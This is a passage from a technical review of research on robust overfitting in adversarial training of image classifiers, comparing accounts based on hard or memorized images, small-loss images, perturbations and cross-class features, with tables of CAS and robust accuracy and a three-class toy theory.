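Lee and colleagues ran a similar experiment with label smoothing. Spreading a tenth of each label's weight evenly over the classes raised robust accuracy when they did it for the hardest images and lowered it when they did it for the easiest. The gain was similar to that from removing the hard images, but clean accuracy fell less. The gain must come from the hard images, since only their labels changed. Their method, difficulty proportional label smoothing, extends this by smoothing each label in proportion to how hard its image is.

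### Images with a small loss

Experiments in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* seem to support the opposite conclusion. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) sorted training images by their loss under attack. With a small attack radius, where robust overfitting does not occur, most images had a small loss. With a large radius, many had a large loss and many had a small one. They then trained a ResNet-18 with a radius of 8/255 and removed images from particular loss ranges.

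Removing large-loss images around epoch 100 still left a pronounced decline in robust test accuracy, while removing small-loss images from the start of training eliminated the decline. Yu and colleagues conclude that the small-loss images cause the overfitting, because the attack on them has become too weak for the network to learn from.

Their third experiment largely reconciles this result with the accounts that blame hard images. They split the small-loss images into those that already had a small loss before the learning-rate cut and those whose loss became small only afterwards, and found that the second group caused most of the decline. These images were harder for the network at first and were fitted late, like the memorized examples in the memorization theorems.

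Why removing large-loss images did not stop the decline needs another explanation. The loss at epoch 100 is a single snapshot, while Lee and colleagues added up mistakes over all of training. Lee and Chung's counts also show that, for a ResNet-18, nearly 23,000 images are neither reliably learnable nor unlearnable, so many remain for the network to memorize after the worst ones are removed. Finally, Lee and colleagues measured whether removal raised robust accuracy, whereas Yu and colleagues measured whether a decline was still visible.

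Yu and colleagues' remedy, minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), keeps every image but raises an image's loss when it falls below a threshold, either by rescaling the loss or by perturbing the network's weights. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) measured how this affects a ResNet-18's confidence on attacked training images. After the first learning-rate cut, standard training gave the true class an average probability of at least 50%, and more than 40% of the images had a loss below 0.5, which means a probability above 61%. With the weight-perturbation version of MLCAT, the average probability was still about 40% at epoch 200, and only 20% of the images had a loss below 0.5.

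That paper also added a loss on clean images to both MLCAT and temporal ensembling. Clean accuracy rose, robust accuracy fell, and the networks became more confident on their training images. In the patch model, this loss teaches the network the true feature. In these experiments, it also seems to encourage the network to learn fragile features, which the patch model does not include.

The late-fitted images are also consistent with Lin's over-memorization account. Lin proposes one general remedy based on it, but limiting how closely a network fits its training data would help under almost any of these accounts.

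### Changing the attack on well-fitted images

Each attacked image combines a natural image with a perturbation, and either could be responsible for the harm. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting from the Feature Generalization Perspective*, tried to separate them. At epoch 100, they chose the training images with an attacked loss below 1.7 and continued in one of three ways:

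- **Baseline.** Training went on unchanged.
- **No perturbation.** The network trained on these images without an attack. Robust test accuracy still declined severely.
- **No image.** They left these images out completely. The decline was much milder.

They infer that the natural images cause robust overfitting, and that perturbations do harm by making the features in those images generalize worse.

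The loss threshold of 1.7 corresponds to a probability of 18% for the true class, compared with 10% for a blind guess among ten classes, so the "small-loss" images include many that the network barely recognizes. Leaving out the small-loss images stops the network from becoming confident about any image, and the memorization theorems would also predict a milder decline in that case.

Removing only the perturbation means the network does ordinary training on a large part of its data, which lowers robustness by itself. The severe decline in that run could therefore come from ordinary training as much as from the natural images.

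Yu and colleagues also varied the training attack radius on the small-loss images from 0 to 24/255, while testing every network at 8/255. Larger radii made the decline in robust test accuracy milder, and at 16/255 or more it almost disappeared. The patch model predicts no such effect, because its attacker never perturbs the noise patches. In a real network, a stronger attack can also disturb the memorized details, which raises the loss and keeps the network from relying on them.

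In another experiment, they tried to induce robust overfitting. Between epochs 50 and 100, before robust test accuracy normally starts to decline, they added an extra perturbation "in the opposite direction" to the training images and then applied the usual attack. Robust test accuracy fell, and gradually increasing the extra perturbation produced a curve like that of robust overfitting.

They take this as evidence that perturbations make features generalize worse, but there is a simpler explanation. The opposite direction presumably lowers the loss. If the extra perturbation shifts an image by 8/255 in that direction, an attack limited to 8/255 can only bring it back close to the original. The network then trains against a much weaker attack than the one used in the test, so its robust test accuracy should fall whatever happens to its features.

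Yu and colleagues propose a cycle that begins when a network is more robust on its training images than on test images. Attacks on the two sets then alter different features, which makes the learned features generalize worse and widens the gap. The theory doesn't exclude memorization, which they name as one source of the initial gap, so their experiments don't distinguish this cycle from memorization.

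They also report that the decline grows with the radius but shrinks when the radius becomes very large. They attribute the smaller decline to the very strong attack, which prevents the network from becoming robust even on its training images. This explanation could also fit the memorization accounts, since a network that cannot fit its hard training images cannot memorize them.

### Features shared by several classes

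*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* explains the decline by the features a network learns, rather than mainly by individual images. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so a wheel helps to tell a car from a bird but not from a truck. The paper's hypothesis is that a network first learns both shared features like this and features specific to one class, then loses the shared ones as training pushes the loss down further, because they also raise the score of the wrong class.

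The measurement uses the network's last layer, where each class score is a sum of contributions from individual features:

1. Attack the test images, and record for each image how much every feature contributes to the score of its true class.
2. Average these contributions over each class.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between every two classes.
4. Add up the positive similarities. The result is the class attribution similarity (CAS).

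With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs, so the maximum is 90. The researchers trained ResNet-18s at three radii. The table gives CAS, then robust test accuracy (%), at three points in training.

| Radius | CAS, epoch 10 | CAS, best epoch | CAS, last epoch | Accuracy, epoch 10 | Accuracy, best epoch | Accuracy, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9 | 47.8 | 42.5 |
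| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8 | 38.7 | 34.1 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8 | 31.3 | 28.1 |

CAS and robust accuracy rose and fell together, and both fell less at the larger radii. At 2/255, where overfitting is mild, the best and last networks had similar values. Shared features also fell on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, under ℓ2 attacks, and in a vision transformer.

Even so, CAS does not determine robustness. At 8/255, the last network had a much lower CAS than the network at epoch 10 (9.0 against 16.7) but was 5.6 points more robust.

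The theory uses three classes. Each class has one private feature, and each pair of classes shares one feature. For an image of class 1, the private feature and the two shared ones are each Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the other features are zero. The network gives weight w₁ to every private feature and w₂ to every shared one. Training minimizes the worst-case difference between the highest wrong-class score and the correct-class score, plus a penalty on large weights.

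One theorem says that training sets w₂ to zero once the radius exceeds some threshold below μ/2, while w₁ stays positive. The threshold follows from a short calculation. Against class 2, the shared feature of classes 1 and 3 is the useful one, and against class 3 it is the shared feature of classes 1 and 2. The attacker picks whichever rival is closer, so only the smaller of the two shared features counts. The smaller of two such Gaussian numbers averages μ − σ/√π. The attack takes 2δ from each feature's contribution, since it can lower the correct class's feature by δ and raise the rival's by δ. Training therefore rewards the weights in proportion to

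- private features: μ − 2δ,
- shared features: μ − σ/√π − 2δ,

and the second becomes negative first, at δ = (μ − σ/√π)/2.

According to a second theorem, raising w₂ up to w₁ always helps robust classification. But the probability in the theorem compares the correct class with only one rival, and a correct prediction requires it to score higher than both. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.36, and robust accuracy on new images is as follows.

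| Radius δ | Private features only | With shared features, against one rival | With shared features, against both rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88% | 96% | 92% |
| 0.4 | 66% | 71% | 57% |

At a radius of 0.2, training keeps the shared features and they help. At 0.4, it drops them, and including them at full weight would make the classifier worse against both rivals. In this model, training drops shared features at about the radius where they stop being useful. The model averages the loss over all possible images instead of a finite training set, so it has no gap between training and test accuracy, and it doesn't describe a network that learns a feature and later forgets it.

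The evidence from soft labels is stronger than the theory. With knowledge distillation, the similarity between classes barely changed from the best epoch to the last, and robust overfitting was much weaker. The paper argues that a teacher's soft labels give some probability to related classes, so training pushes the student less to suppress the features those classes share. In a third theorem, label smoothing raises the radius at which training drops the shared features.

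But soft labels also reduce the pressure to memorize hard images, so the memorization accounts predict the same improvement. Memorization could cause the fall in CAS as well, because a network that becomes very confident on its training images has to push the class scores apart, and this probably makes the features behind them less similar.

The memorization proofs make no direct prediction about CAS because they assume only two classes. An experiment with two classes could test the accounts against each other, since a feature that both classes share cannot help tell them apart. If robust overfitting remained just as strong in a network trained only on cats and dogs, forgetting shared features could not be its main cause.
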